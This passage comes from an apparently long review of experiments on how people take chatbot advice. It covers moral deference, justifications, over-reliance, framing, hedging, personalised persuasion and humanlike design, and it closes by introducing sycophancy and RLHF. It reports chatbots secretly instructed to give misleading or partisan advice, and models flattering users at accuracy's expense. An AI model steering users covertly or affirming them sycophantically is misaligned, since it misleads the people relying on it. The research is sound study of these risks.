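The philosopher Ethan Landes, who helped draw the contrast between authority machines and inspiration machines, has since studied how people respond to moral advice from a chatbot. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested for deference in two ways. If people defer because they think well of an adviser, the same advice should persuade them less when it comes from one they think badly of. If they judge the reasons for themselves, leaving out the reasons should make the advice less persuasive.

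The participants, all in the United Kingdom, read everyday dilemmas that pitted self-interest against consideration for someone else. In one, a person has agreed to sell their uncle an old laptop for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (the self-interested option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a doctorate in philosophy. People who read self-interested advice gave answers about 13 points lower than people who read altruistic advice. The label did not detectably change this gap, although participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 against 51.1 out of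 100). With so few people, a large effect could have gone undetected. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 11 points for the label's effect on the gap, nearly as big as the gap itself.

The second experiment, with 490 people, gave participants a better basis for judging the adviser. They first answered a dilemma, then tried out a live chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either very useful advice or advice that only looked useful. When one participant asked how to handle a group project with lazy teammates, the bad version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants then saw their original dilemma again, with sensible advice from the first experiment that appeared to come from the same chatbot.

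After two questions, people who had used the good version rated its advice at 38.0 on a scale from −50 to 50, while those who had used the bad version rated it at −33.4, a gap of more than three standard deviations (d = 3.44). Yet the chatbot's record had no detectable effect on how far its later advice moved people. In the statistical model, self-interested advice moved participants 17.6 points towards self-interest whichever version they had used. Altruistic advice moved them 6 points the other way if the chatbot had a good record and 11 if it had a bad one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Landes and colleagues used only two dilemmas, both chosen because advice had shifted answers to them in the first experiment, so these shifts are probably larger than for everyday dilemmas in general.

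People were evidently not following AdviceAI because they thought it reliable. They might have found its arguments convincing, or they might have gone along with any reply that looked sensible. To find out which, the third experiment varied the arguments. Its 663 participants all used the good version of the chatbot and then received a self-interested recommendation in one of three forms:

- **Good reasons:** the advice from the earlier experiments, which argued for example that the extra $100 could pay for a future upgrade and that the uncle would probably understand.
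- **No reasons:** a blunt recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma, which made it as long as the others.
- **Absurd reasons:** a recommendation with arguments such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards self-interest, and good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons moved people 6.9 points away from self-interest. The form of the reply accounted for about 10% of the variation in how far people moved (partial η² = .10).

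Landes and colleagues conclude that users decide whether to defer one reply at a time, skimming each reply for obvious faults and accepting its recommendation if it "seems good enough". They urge caution about the finding that absurd reasons backfired, because they had not predicted it in their preregistered hypotheses.

Most participants, however, reported that AdviceAI had not affected their answer, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change it. Those who had read good reasons also reported rethinking their answer more than those who had read none. If Landes and colleagues are right, users' own reports are a poor measure of whether they think for themselves.

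### Users may have supplied the reasons themselves

The "no reasons" reply did contain some reasoning. Its summary included the uncle's $200 offer and the $300 that the website might bring in, and the $100 difference is the main argument for selling online. A participant who read "sell the laptop for more money" may have thought again about the money and decided that it mattered more than they first thought. In that case, the recommendation prompted reasoning without supplying an argument, as the joke did when it sent the biologist back to her draft.

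The absurd reply also recommended selling for $300 and mentioned the $200. If any recommendation were enough to make people reconsider the money, this one should have moved them towards self-interest too. It did not, so the apparent quality of the reply must matter somehow. But the effect of quality could itself involve reasoning, since someone who hears only silly arguments for an option may infer that there are no better ones.

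It is also too soon to say that good reasons added nothing. If the groups were of equal size, the published averages imply that recommendations with good reasons moved people about 10 points, 3 more than recommendations without reasons. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −1 to 7, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of the recommendation.

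A stricter test would use advice whose main justification users could not guess. For example, a chatbot could estimate a plumber's bill and mention the call-out fee to only half the users. The experimenter would then reveal that the chatbot had made up its total, and see who went back to their first estimate. It would also help to include a group that rereads the question without any advice, since some people change their answers simply because they are asked twice. Landes and colleagues had no such group, but repetition alone cannot explain their results, because altruistic and self-interested advice pushed people in opposite directions.

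### Advice as a way out of a dilemma

A larger experiment found the same pattern with a very different moral problem. In *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) presented 1,269 people with a sacrificial dilemma, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save others. Participants saw what looked like a screenshot of ChatGPT giving advice, either alone or with a short justification. They accepted the advice no more readily with a justification than without one, even when the researchers attributed it to a human moral adviser instead.

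The result puzzled the researchers because a chatbot has little authority on moral questions. In an earlier version of the paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), they remark that nothing recommends a "stochastic parrot" without moral convictions as a moral adviser. (The phrase is a common disparaging name for a program that strings words together by probability.) The experiment did not support the natural guess that people follow chatbots because they produce plausible arguments. Krügel and colleagues suggest instead that advice offers people an easy escape from a dilemma. Someone who sees a strong case on both sides and dislikes having to choose may welcome anything that settles the matter. Chatbots make this existing temptation easier to give in to because they can advise on almost anything at any time.

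*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation with four studies, found that the content of advice affects whether people follow it. In nine sacrificial dilemmas, advice to keep to a moral rule reliably increased the number of people who did so, while advice to do whatever produced the best outcome had little effect. If advice were only a means of escape, a recommendation to sacrifice someone should have worked as well as a recommendation not to. When an AI and a human gave conflicting advice, participants went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, and showed no general preference for either adviser.

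Wolff still regards advice as a shortcut that saves effort. The two ideas are compatible, because people may be glad to stop deliberating but still accept only a verdict they can live with. A person who already feels that it would be terrible to kill a stranger may need very little encouragement not to. This would also explain why the justification added so little in the experiment by Krügel and colleagues. Both sides of a sacrificial dilemma are clear from its description, so anyone who wanted an argument for the recommendation could easily supply one, as with the laptop.

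### When the verdict is welcome and the reasoning is not

A user can agree with a recommendation but reject the reasons for it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, the experiment in which Park and colleagues offered people three chatbots based on their own values, included this case. For example, a participant who cared more about other people than about success might read about someone deciding whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. One chatbot would recommend the party because going would show care for the friend. Another would also recommend it, but because going would demonstrate competence and strengthen the person's reputation.

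When choosing which chatbot to ask for advice, participants picked the one with the right verdict and the right reasons 31% of the time and the one with the right verdict and the wrong reasons 29% of the time, a difference that was not significant (p = .54). They picked the chatbot that gave the opposite verdict more often, but this result is harder to interpret. They may have wanted reasons they shared or a second opinion. The researchers had also written replies that gave the opposite verdict for the other value's reasons, which could have helped separate these explanations, but did not show them to participants as a fourth chatbot.

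Reasons may matter more when users cannot see an adviser's next answer. Participants later imagined consulting the same chatbots about new personal problems, such as how to respond to an apology. Among those who chose any of the three, 41% chose the chatbot with the right verdict and reasons, and 30% chose the one with only the right verdict (p = .054). An adviser's reasons can help users predict what it will recommend in a different situation, where concern for reputation and concern for friends might lead to different verdicts. The evidence is weak, however, and the experiment measured which adviser people chose, not whether any adviser changed their minds.

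An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people notice bad reasoning. Each of 800 people saw a picture and a short text about a social situation, along with an AI's verdict and step-by-step reasoning on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and damaged the rest by removing an essential step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants judged whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the verdict.

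| Reasoning shown | Share who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Essential step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Treating the 15.5% who reported an error in sound reasoning as false alarms gives a rough sensitivity ($d'$ in signal detection theory) of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and only 0.7 for missing steps. Missing steps also barely reduced people's agreement. Noticing one requires working out what the argument needed, which takes more thought than spotting two sentences that conflict.

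People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (r = −0.29). Park and colleagues take this to mean that people who like a conclusion look less closely at how the AI reached it. The correlation could also run the other way, because someone who notices an error has a reason to disagree. The table also shows that agreement fell by about 0.8 points when the AI made something up, which suggests that people did not ignore the reasoning altogether. They may have scrutinized it more than chatbot users ordinarily do, since the researchers asked every participant directly whether there was an error.

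### Reasons that are cheap to check

By 2022, researchers had repeatedly found that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that the explanations in those experiments had been too much trouble to check. Their idea was that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

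$$qL > k,$$

where $q$ is how likely the user thinks it is that the advice is wrong, $L$ is the loss from following wrong advice, and $k$ is the cost of checking it. If a user expects one recommendation in five to be wrong, and a mistake would cost 50 pounds, it is worth spending up to 10 pounds' worth of effort on a check that would catch the mistake.

An explanation can affect both sides of this inequality. It reduces $k$ by showing the user where to look, which encourages checking, but it also reduces the user's estimate of $q$ by making the adviser seem competent, which discourages checking. The hope and the worry about explanations can therefore both be justified, and whether users check more or less depends on which effect is larger.

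Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to pick the right exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was correct 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the line.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Solving a 50 by 50 maze alone takes a long time, so the highlighted route saved a lot of effort in verifying the answer. The researchers had expected a benefit in the 25 by 25 mazes too. In other experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted line instead of written directions like "left, up, right". It also fell when participants could earn more for correct answers.

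Reasons are unusually easy to check in a maze, because an unbroken path to an exit proves that the exit is right and a path through a wall is plainly a mistake. There is no such clear test for the argument that an uncle will understand. A user can think about whether it is true and how much it matters, but that takes about as much effort as thinking about the dilemma without help. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, moral reasons are therefore among those least likely to make people check, which fits what Landes and colleagues found.

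Kim and colleagues looked for features of ordinary chatbot answers that help users check them with little effort. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Some answers were right and some wrong, and each appeared with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

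People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not insert these into otherwise identical texts, so something else about those three may have reduced reliance. Still, the result agrees with the high detection rate for contradictions in *Critical or Compliant?*. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, calls the experiment by Kim and colleagues the cleanest evidence so far that making an answer easier to verify has a different effect from making it look more authoritative or complete.

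When an explanation appears to improve people's decisions, it may only have made them more compliant. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Taken at face value, those figures mean a net gain of about 3 percentage points in good decisions if the AI is right three times in four, and no gain if it is right only one time in three. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Something similar may have happened in Benk and Miller's word puzzle, where people were most inclined to say yes when the recommendation came with an explanation.

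Designers can therefore judge a reason by what the user can do with it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. A link to rents in another city helps users consider the evidence if they open it. A paragraph assuring them that the chatbot has considered the cost of living doesn't help them do either.

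### More reasons, same donations

In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people found the chatbot much more convincing than human advisers (d = 0.91), but its advice had no clear effect on how much they gave. They decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of 97 pounds between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. The chatbot, ChatGPT-5.5, wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for human advisers, and the odds that it gave reasons for a recommendation were about ten times as high. Average donations were 25.8 pounds after talking to the chatbot, 28.3 after talking to a person and 30.4 with no advice, differences that could be due to chance.

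Maier and colleagues also compared conversations within the experiment. Donors whose adviser justified a recommendation did not change their planned donation significantly more than donors whose adviser gave no justification. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that controlled whether advisers gave reasons, because here the advisers chose when to give them. For instance, an adviser might argue harder with someone who seems reluctant, which could hide a real effect.

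The chatbot's recommendations probably explain the lack of movement. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all 97 pounds to charity in each of 20 attempts. But when it named a sum in conversation, it suggested 36.7 pounds on average, almost the same as the 35.9 pounds that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think the model accommodated the user's point of view. If so, many of its reasons supported something close to what the user already had in mind, so those reasons had little to change.

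Landes and colleagues, by contrast, fixed the recommendation in advance, and it often went against the participant's first answer. Their participants also used a slider to say what someone else should do about a laptop, and changing their answer had no consequences for them, whereas the donors were deciding about money they might win.

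## What an answer includes and how it sounds

Many practical questions have several defensible answers, and a chatbot usually gives one of them. Helming and Marsh (2026) illustrate this in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, their guidelines for politicians and officials who consult chatbots, written for AlgorithmWatch. Their example is the question "What's the best approach to reducing urban traffic congestion?" One reply could recommend congestion pricing, which charges drivers to use busy roads at busy times, because it is the most efficient solution. Another could recommend more public transport, because it serves people of all incomes equally. Helming and Marsh consider both replies factually defensible.

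The replies differ because the question leaves open whether "best" means most efficient or fairest. Congestion pricing does well on efficiency, which depends on how much traffic each policy removes and what it costs. Fairness depends on who pays and who benefits, and pricing looks worse than a better bus service by that standard because a cleaner would pay the same charge as a banker. An official could confirm the first reply's claim that pricing cuts peak traffic by 15–25% and never notice that the reply left out who would pay.

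People who judge policies by different criteria can still support the same one. A city could spend the revenue from a congestion charge on cheaper buses, so someone who cares most about fairness might support the charge too. But a user can only make that argument after noticing that the chatbot judged the policies by efficiency.

Helming and Marsh advise officials to ask again with other people's interests included in the question. In their worked example, the chatbot first recommends pricing, then public transport when an official asks how to reduce congestion "while limiting costs for low-income commuters". The change is reasonable, because the official has asked a different question. They also warn against treating similar answers as a consensus, since ten officials who separately consult the same chatbot may all reach the same view of the problem after hearing from only one adviser.

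### Different models, different advice

The choice of model can matter as much as the wording of the question. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* describes a test of eight models on one workplace dilemma, in which a colleague in a responsible job shows signs of possible impairment. The researchers varied the setting (such as hospitals, airlines, banks and law firms), the level of risk, the evidence and any duty to report. Each model had to choose whether to handle the matter informally or report it through official channels.

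The article profiles four of the models. ChatGPT gave the longest and most structured replies and treated a report to the personnel department as routine. Gemini emphasised openness and workplace culture when little was at stake, but moved quickly to formal safety procedures as the risk rose. DeepSeek focused on liability and fitness for duty. Mistral favoured talking directly to the colleague and never recommended a formal report, even when patients or passengers might be in danger.

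A single model's advice could also change with its settings. When the researchers switched Mistral to its "thinking" mode in a high-risk aviation case, it recommended immediate escalation instead of informal handling. At a given level of risk, an explicit duty to report made little difference to the models' recommendations, so a manager with such a duty could receive advice that gives it little weight.

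The article's title refers to users' decisions, but the researchers tested only models. Two managers could receive opposite advice and still do the same thing if one of them ignores it. To find out whether differences between answers matter in practice, experimenters have to give people different answers and measure what they do next.

### Framing, order and anchoring

Framing is the way a choice is worded or which aspects of it the wording emphasises. A patient may feel differently about an operation that 90 in 100 people survive than about one that kills 10 in 100, although the facts are the same. The two traffic replies are framed differently in a looser sense, because each includes facts the other omits. A reader who changes their mind after learning a new fact may be reasoning well, but rewording the same survival rate gives the patient no reason to choose differently.

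The order of information can also matter. People may give extra weight to what they see first (a primacy effect) or most recently (a recency effect). Anchoring is the tendency for numerical judgements to move towards an initial figure, even an arbitrary one. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People gave higher estimates after seeing the number 65 than after seeing 10. Similarly, a chatbot that mentions a £140 plumbing bill might raise a user's own estimate of the cost, even if the user has no reason to trust the figure.

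Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, varied the slant of AI summaries and when participants read them. They rewrote Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for four products, including a camera and a dog leash, to give each product a positive and a negative version covering the same features. The 278 participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They read the seller's description, then either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and then the other. After each stage, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

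The summary moved people's opinion of the product toward its slant by an average of 0.64 points. The researchers' statistical model implies a shift of about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, especially when they came first. A negative summary placed before the reviews lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by 0.3. Customer reviews had about the same influence whether they came before or after the summary, and when the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

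These results matter for online shops and search engines that put an AI summary at the top of the page. In the experiment, everyone went on to read the reviews, which could correct a misleading first impression. But Wang and colleagues point out that many people who see an AI summary online never click through to the sources.

They also conclude that people underestimate the influence of summaries. Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose someone reads a negative summary of a camera, lowers her rating, and then finds four reviews that describe the same faults. Only the summary changed her rating, but she may still be right that the reviews helped her more, because they gave her grounds for believing the summary.

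Summaries can also become slanted without anyone intending it. Alessa and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that language models changed the sentiment of the text they summarised in 26.42% of cases, for instance from neutral to negative. Shoppers in the study were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the original. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* attributes the increase to positive framing. The summaries those shoppers read may have been framed positively, but models do not generally make reviews more positive. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, the most common change in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral.

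*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) found that AI summaries influenced readers' opinions even when the summaries were accurate and nobody had asked the model to persuade. The 1,912 participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of Ethnic Studies departments. Some read summaries by GPT-4o and others read summaries from Wikipedia. Karell, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, calls the effects modest but thinks they could build up in people who often use chatbots for facts. Wikipedia's writers also have to decide what to include, so the comparison shows that the choice of account matters, but not which account was slanted.

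### Politically slanted chatbots

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of deliberate slant. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old, hidden instructions to answer as a liberal or a conservative, and used a version without a partisan slant as a control. The 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, did not know their chatbot might be biased.

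In one task, participants played a city mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, sent it to the chatbot for feedback, discussed it in up to twenty messages, and submitted a final version. The table gives the average change in budget shares, with 95% confidence intervals, for participants whose chatbot had the opposite politics to their own.

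| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 points (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 points (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 points (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 points (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 points (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 points (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 points (−4.4 to 0.7) |

The Democrats and the Republicans both moved towards the chatbot's politics and away from their own party's. Some of these changes might have happened with any chatbot, so the comparison with the control group is more informative. In that comparison, the effects were clear only on education and veterans among the Democrats, and on education and public safety among the Republicans.

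Fisher and colleagues found that the three versions of the chatbot used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but stressed different aspects of the problem. The conservative chatbot referred to the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one to investment in a more equitable society. Framing may therefore explain the effect, but the experiment can't isolate its influence, because the researchers varied the chatbot's politics as a whole. Some participants may also have copied the numbers the chatbot suggested, since 48% asked for its opinion on the budget.

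Only 54% of the people with a biased chatbot realised that it was biased, and they were influenced about as much as those who did not. Fisher and colleagues caution that the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit from noticing the bias. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were influenced less on some measures, though they may have differed in other ways too.

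In another task, participants reported their opinions on obscure political topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. Although the control chatbot had declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions in a standard political questionnaire, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on policies that liberals tend to support, such as multifamily housing. Its answers were not necessarily slanted, because people can reasonably form a view of a policy once they learn what it does, and no group learned about the topics from another source for comparison. A later section covers several methods developers have for making political answers more balanced.

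### How certain an answer sounds

Two replies with the same content can differ in how certain they sound. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of a mistake. If so, a confident tone can reduce checking by making a mistake seem less likely, and a hedge such as "I think" or "possibly" can encourage people to check.

An AI's stated certainty can also affect how confident people feel in their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the advice was correct made less difference, with average ratings of 5.8 and 5.7. The effects are small, but they suggest that people paid more attention to how sure the AI was than to whether it was right.

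Paying attention to how certain a system sounds is sensible if it is usually right when it sounds sure, but language models often aren't. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research from 2023 in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that a model's hedges do not reliably match its internal confidence (the probabilities it computes for its possible answers). Because these findings are about what models write, they don't show whether users would decide better if the hedges were accurate.

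*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedging in a task where people worked with an AI in turns and could accept or reject what it produced. In one version, the researchers knew which turns were wrong and added a hedge to only those. Acceptance of wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns fell from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two rates, which shows how well people told right from wrong, doubled from 20 percentage points to 40.

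In another version, the AI hedged whenever its own calculations indicated uncertainty. It hedged on 29 wrong turns but also on 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong turns it flagged fell by 15.8 points, and acceptance of correct turns fell by 18.4. Neither change was statistically significant, but if anything these hedges made people more suspicious of correct and wrong turns alike. The first version helped because the researchers knew the answers, which no real adviser does. The experiment shows that users respond sensibly to well-placed hedges, but developers still have the harder task of working out where to put them.

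Showing uncertainty in more detail does not necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) led people to agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding errors. Marking uncertainty about whole relationships between things led people to click fewer links and search the web less. People may have treated the markings as a check already done for them.

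Hedging may also affect whether people keep using an adviser. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes research in which confident people were more persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while people who hedged kept more of their listeners' trust. The same pattern might hold for chatbots if users discover the mistakes, but some mistakes are hard to discover. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to move to another city, and then moves, will rarely find out how staying would have turned out.

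### Conversation and false information

Answers also vary in how conversational they sound. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 participants, who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

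Participants judged the information more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational, even when the claim was absurd. Liao and Sundar explain this with the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines lack human qualities such as intuition. A conversational style seems to weaken that assumption and make users somewhat less cautious. Sundar adds that a conversational reply seems tailor-made because it addresses the user's exact question.

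The experiment also compared four ways of helping people verify the reply:

- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that users had to click to check the information before they could proceed
- the same kind of button, but optional
- no help

The warning icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check the information, and nearly half of participants did so when they had the choice. Those who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with, so their lower trust may not be entirely due to the tool. This problem does not arise in the group for whom clicking was compulsory. Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found the claims, so the results do not show how many would have acted on them. For example, someone might find a chatbot's claim about ginger fairly credible and still go to their chemotherapy appointment.

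*The Decision to Verify* (2026) comes closer to measuring over-reliance. Its participants could check a chatbot's answers, and 87% used at least one fact-checking tool. Even so, they agreed more often with a warm chatbot specifically when it was wrong. Fact-checking tools are therefore only a partial remedy, since people may check some answers and accept others because they like the tone.

### Matching the user's personality or circumstances

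A chatbot that knows something about its user can adapt its manner, its arguments or both. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) varied the two separately. In the study, 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market ranked three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments, given figures from real companies and arguments for and against each one. They then discussed their ranking with a chatbot based on GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The chatbot always argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, and each of the six possible rankings was used equally often.

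For half the participants, the chatbot matched its style to their scores on a personality test, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. For the others, it used a flat tone. Independently of style, half of all participants received arguments that referred to their job, income, household and values. The chatbot might tell someone who valued security that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The order of the arguments and the evidence about the companies stayed the same.

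When the arguments referred to their circumstances, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when the arguments did not. Matching the style raised the figure from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

Rahman and colleagues measured how far each person's ranking of the companies was from the chatbot's by adding up how many places apart each company was in the two rankings. If the rankings differ only in the order of the top two companies, each is one place out, so the distance is 2. The greatest possible distance is 4. People moved 1.48 points closer to the chatbot's ranking when the chatbot referred to their circumstances and 0.98 points closer when it did not.

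Participants who received the personal arguments did not rate the chatbot as detectably more correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy, but they did say it had influenced them more. A developer who only asked users how much they trusted the chatbot would have missed the effect on their decisions.

Arguments that referred to participants' circumstances changed how they ranked the companies, but did not detectably change how strongly they wanted to invest in the ones the chatbot favoured. Participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company before and after the conversation. Their preference for the chatbot's top choice over its bottom choice grew by about 27 points with or without these personal arguments.

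In this experiment, the chatbot's ranking had nothing to do with the participant. The chatbot used the same kinds of personal facts to support whichever ranking it had been given, much as the chatbots in Park and colleagues' experiment used a person's values to argue for opposite choices. Someone's age and income do bear on how they should invest, so an argument that mentions such facts can seem to come from an adviser who has worked out what suits the user, even when the conclusion was fixed beforehand.

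### Should an adviser seem human?

Chatbots have many features that make them resemble people. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, tried ten prompts, from questions about the weather to confessions of loneliness, on each of six popular chatbots. They found personal names, warm affirmations and first-person phrases such as "I'm here for you", and most of the chatbots displayed their replies gradually, as if typing. Bhat and Long argue that such features create an illusion of emotional understanding, but they did not measure how users respond. The typing is a doubtful example, because language models produce text a piece at a time, and displaying each piece as it arrives saves the user from waiting.

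In *Resisting Humanization*, Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen (2026) argue for restraint in making AI systems seem human. People are used to talking with other people, so when an interface resembles a conversation, they may expect competence, care or responsibility that the system cannot provide. These expectations can influence whether they accept its advice. Rossi and colleagues think the danger is greatest for people in distress, who have the most reason to want someone to understand them.

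One example is Little Window, a chatbot launched in 2017 by Chayn, a non-profit that supports survivors of gender-based violence. The chatbot answered questions and directed people to pages on Chayn's website. When staff reviewed the conversations, they found that many distressed users thought they were talking to a human, despite notices saying otherwise. Chayn took the chatbot offline in April 2020.

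In 2025 Chayn released Survivor AI, which uses a language model to help people ask online platforms to remove intimate images shared without their consent. It takes users through a series of steps instead of holding a conversation, and tells them which steps use the model. Chayn still tries to make it welcoming, with calming colours and information in manageable amounts.

The case is good evidence that a notice may fail to correct the impression a conversation creates. It does not test whether a plainer design gives better results, because the two tools do different jobs. A form suits someone who wants an image taken down, but without a conversation, someone who does not yet know what help they need may find it harder to explain their situation.

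Another objection is that a plain style may itself suggest expertise, because official letters, medical reports and reference books are impersonal. Many users also assume that machines are more objective and accurate than people, as McVerry notes in describing the thinking behind Liao and Sundar's verification tools. A chatbot without a personality might encourage that assumption.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) provides some support for this objection. In the study, 407 British participants read about an invented city planning a flood barrier, and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended to cover the project's risks. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The assistant was either neutral or warm, with emojis and praise such as "Great question". It either gave plain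 explanations or related them to the participant's work or hobbies.

The neutral assistant with plain explanations reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal references alone made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. With both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people saw the plain assistant as cold but competent, and competence may matter more than friendliness in a judgement about flood risk. Participants rated its competence slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The personal references also made replies about 21 words longer without adding any information about the budget, which may have diluted the arguments.

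The assistant's style had no detectable effect on what people decided. With each version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it later approved it. An adviser can therefore have a large influence without any warmth or personal touch.

This does not undermine Chayn's reason for withdrawing Little Window, which was that people in danger thought a human was listening to them. A plainer interface makes that mistake less likely, but it may do little to stop people from giving a machine's advice too much weight. Survivor AI's labels, which tell users where it uses a language model, may be more useful for that.

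## Agreeing with the user or challenging them

A woman tells a chatbot that she walked out of her sister's birthday dinner because her ex-boyfriend was there, and that she thinks she was right to leave. The chatbot could agree, or it could point out that her sister may have been hurt. Either reply could be warm or dry, so whether the chatbot takes the user's side is a separate design choice from its tone. She may have been right to leave, and agreement is sycophantic only if it comes at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

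Early research on sycophancy mostly measured agreement with explicit claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied "social sycophancy", in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A chatbot can do this while contradicting what the user wrote, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

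### How training makes a model agreeable

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's judgements of its replies. This second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. Raters compare pairs of replies to the same message and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of reply that raters prefer.
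3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring replies more often.
4. The developer releases the result, which becomes the default for everyone who uses it.

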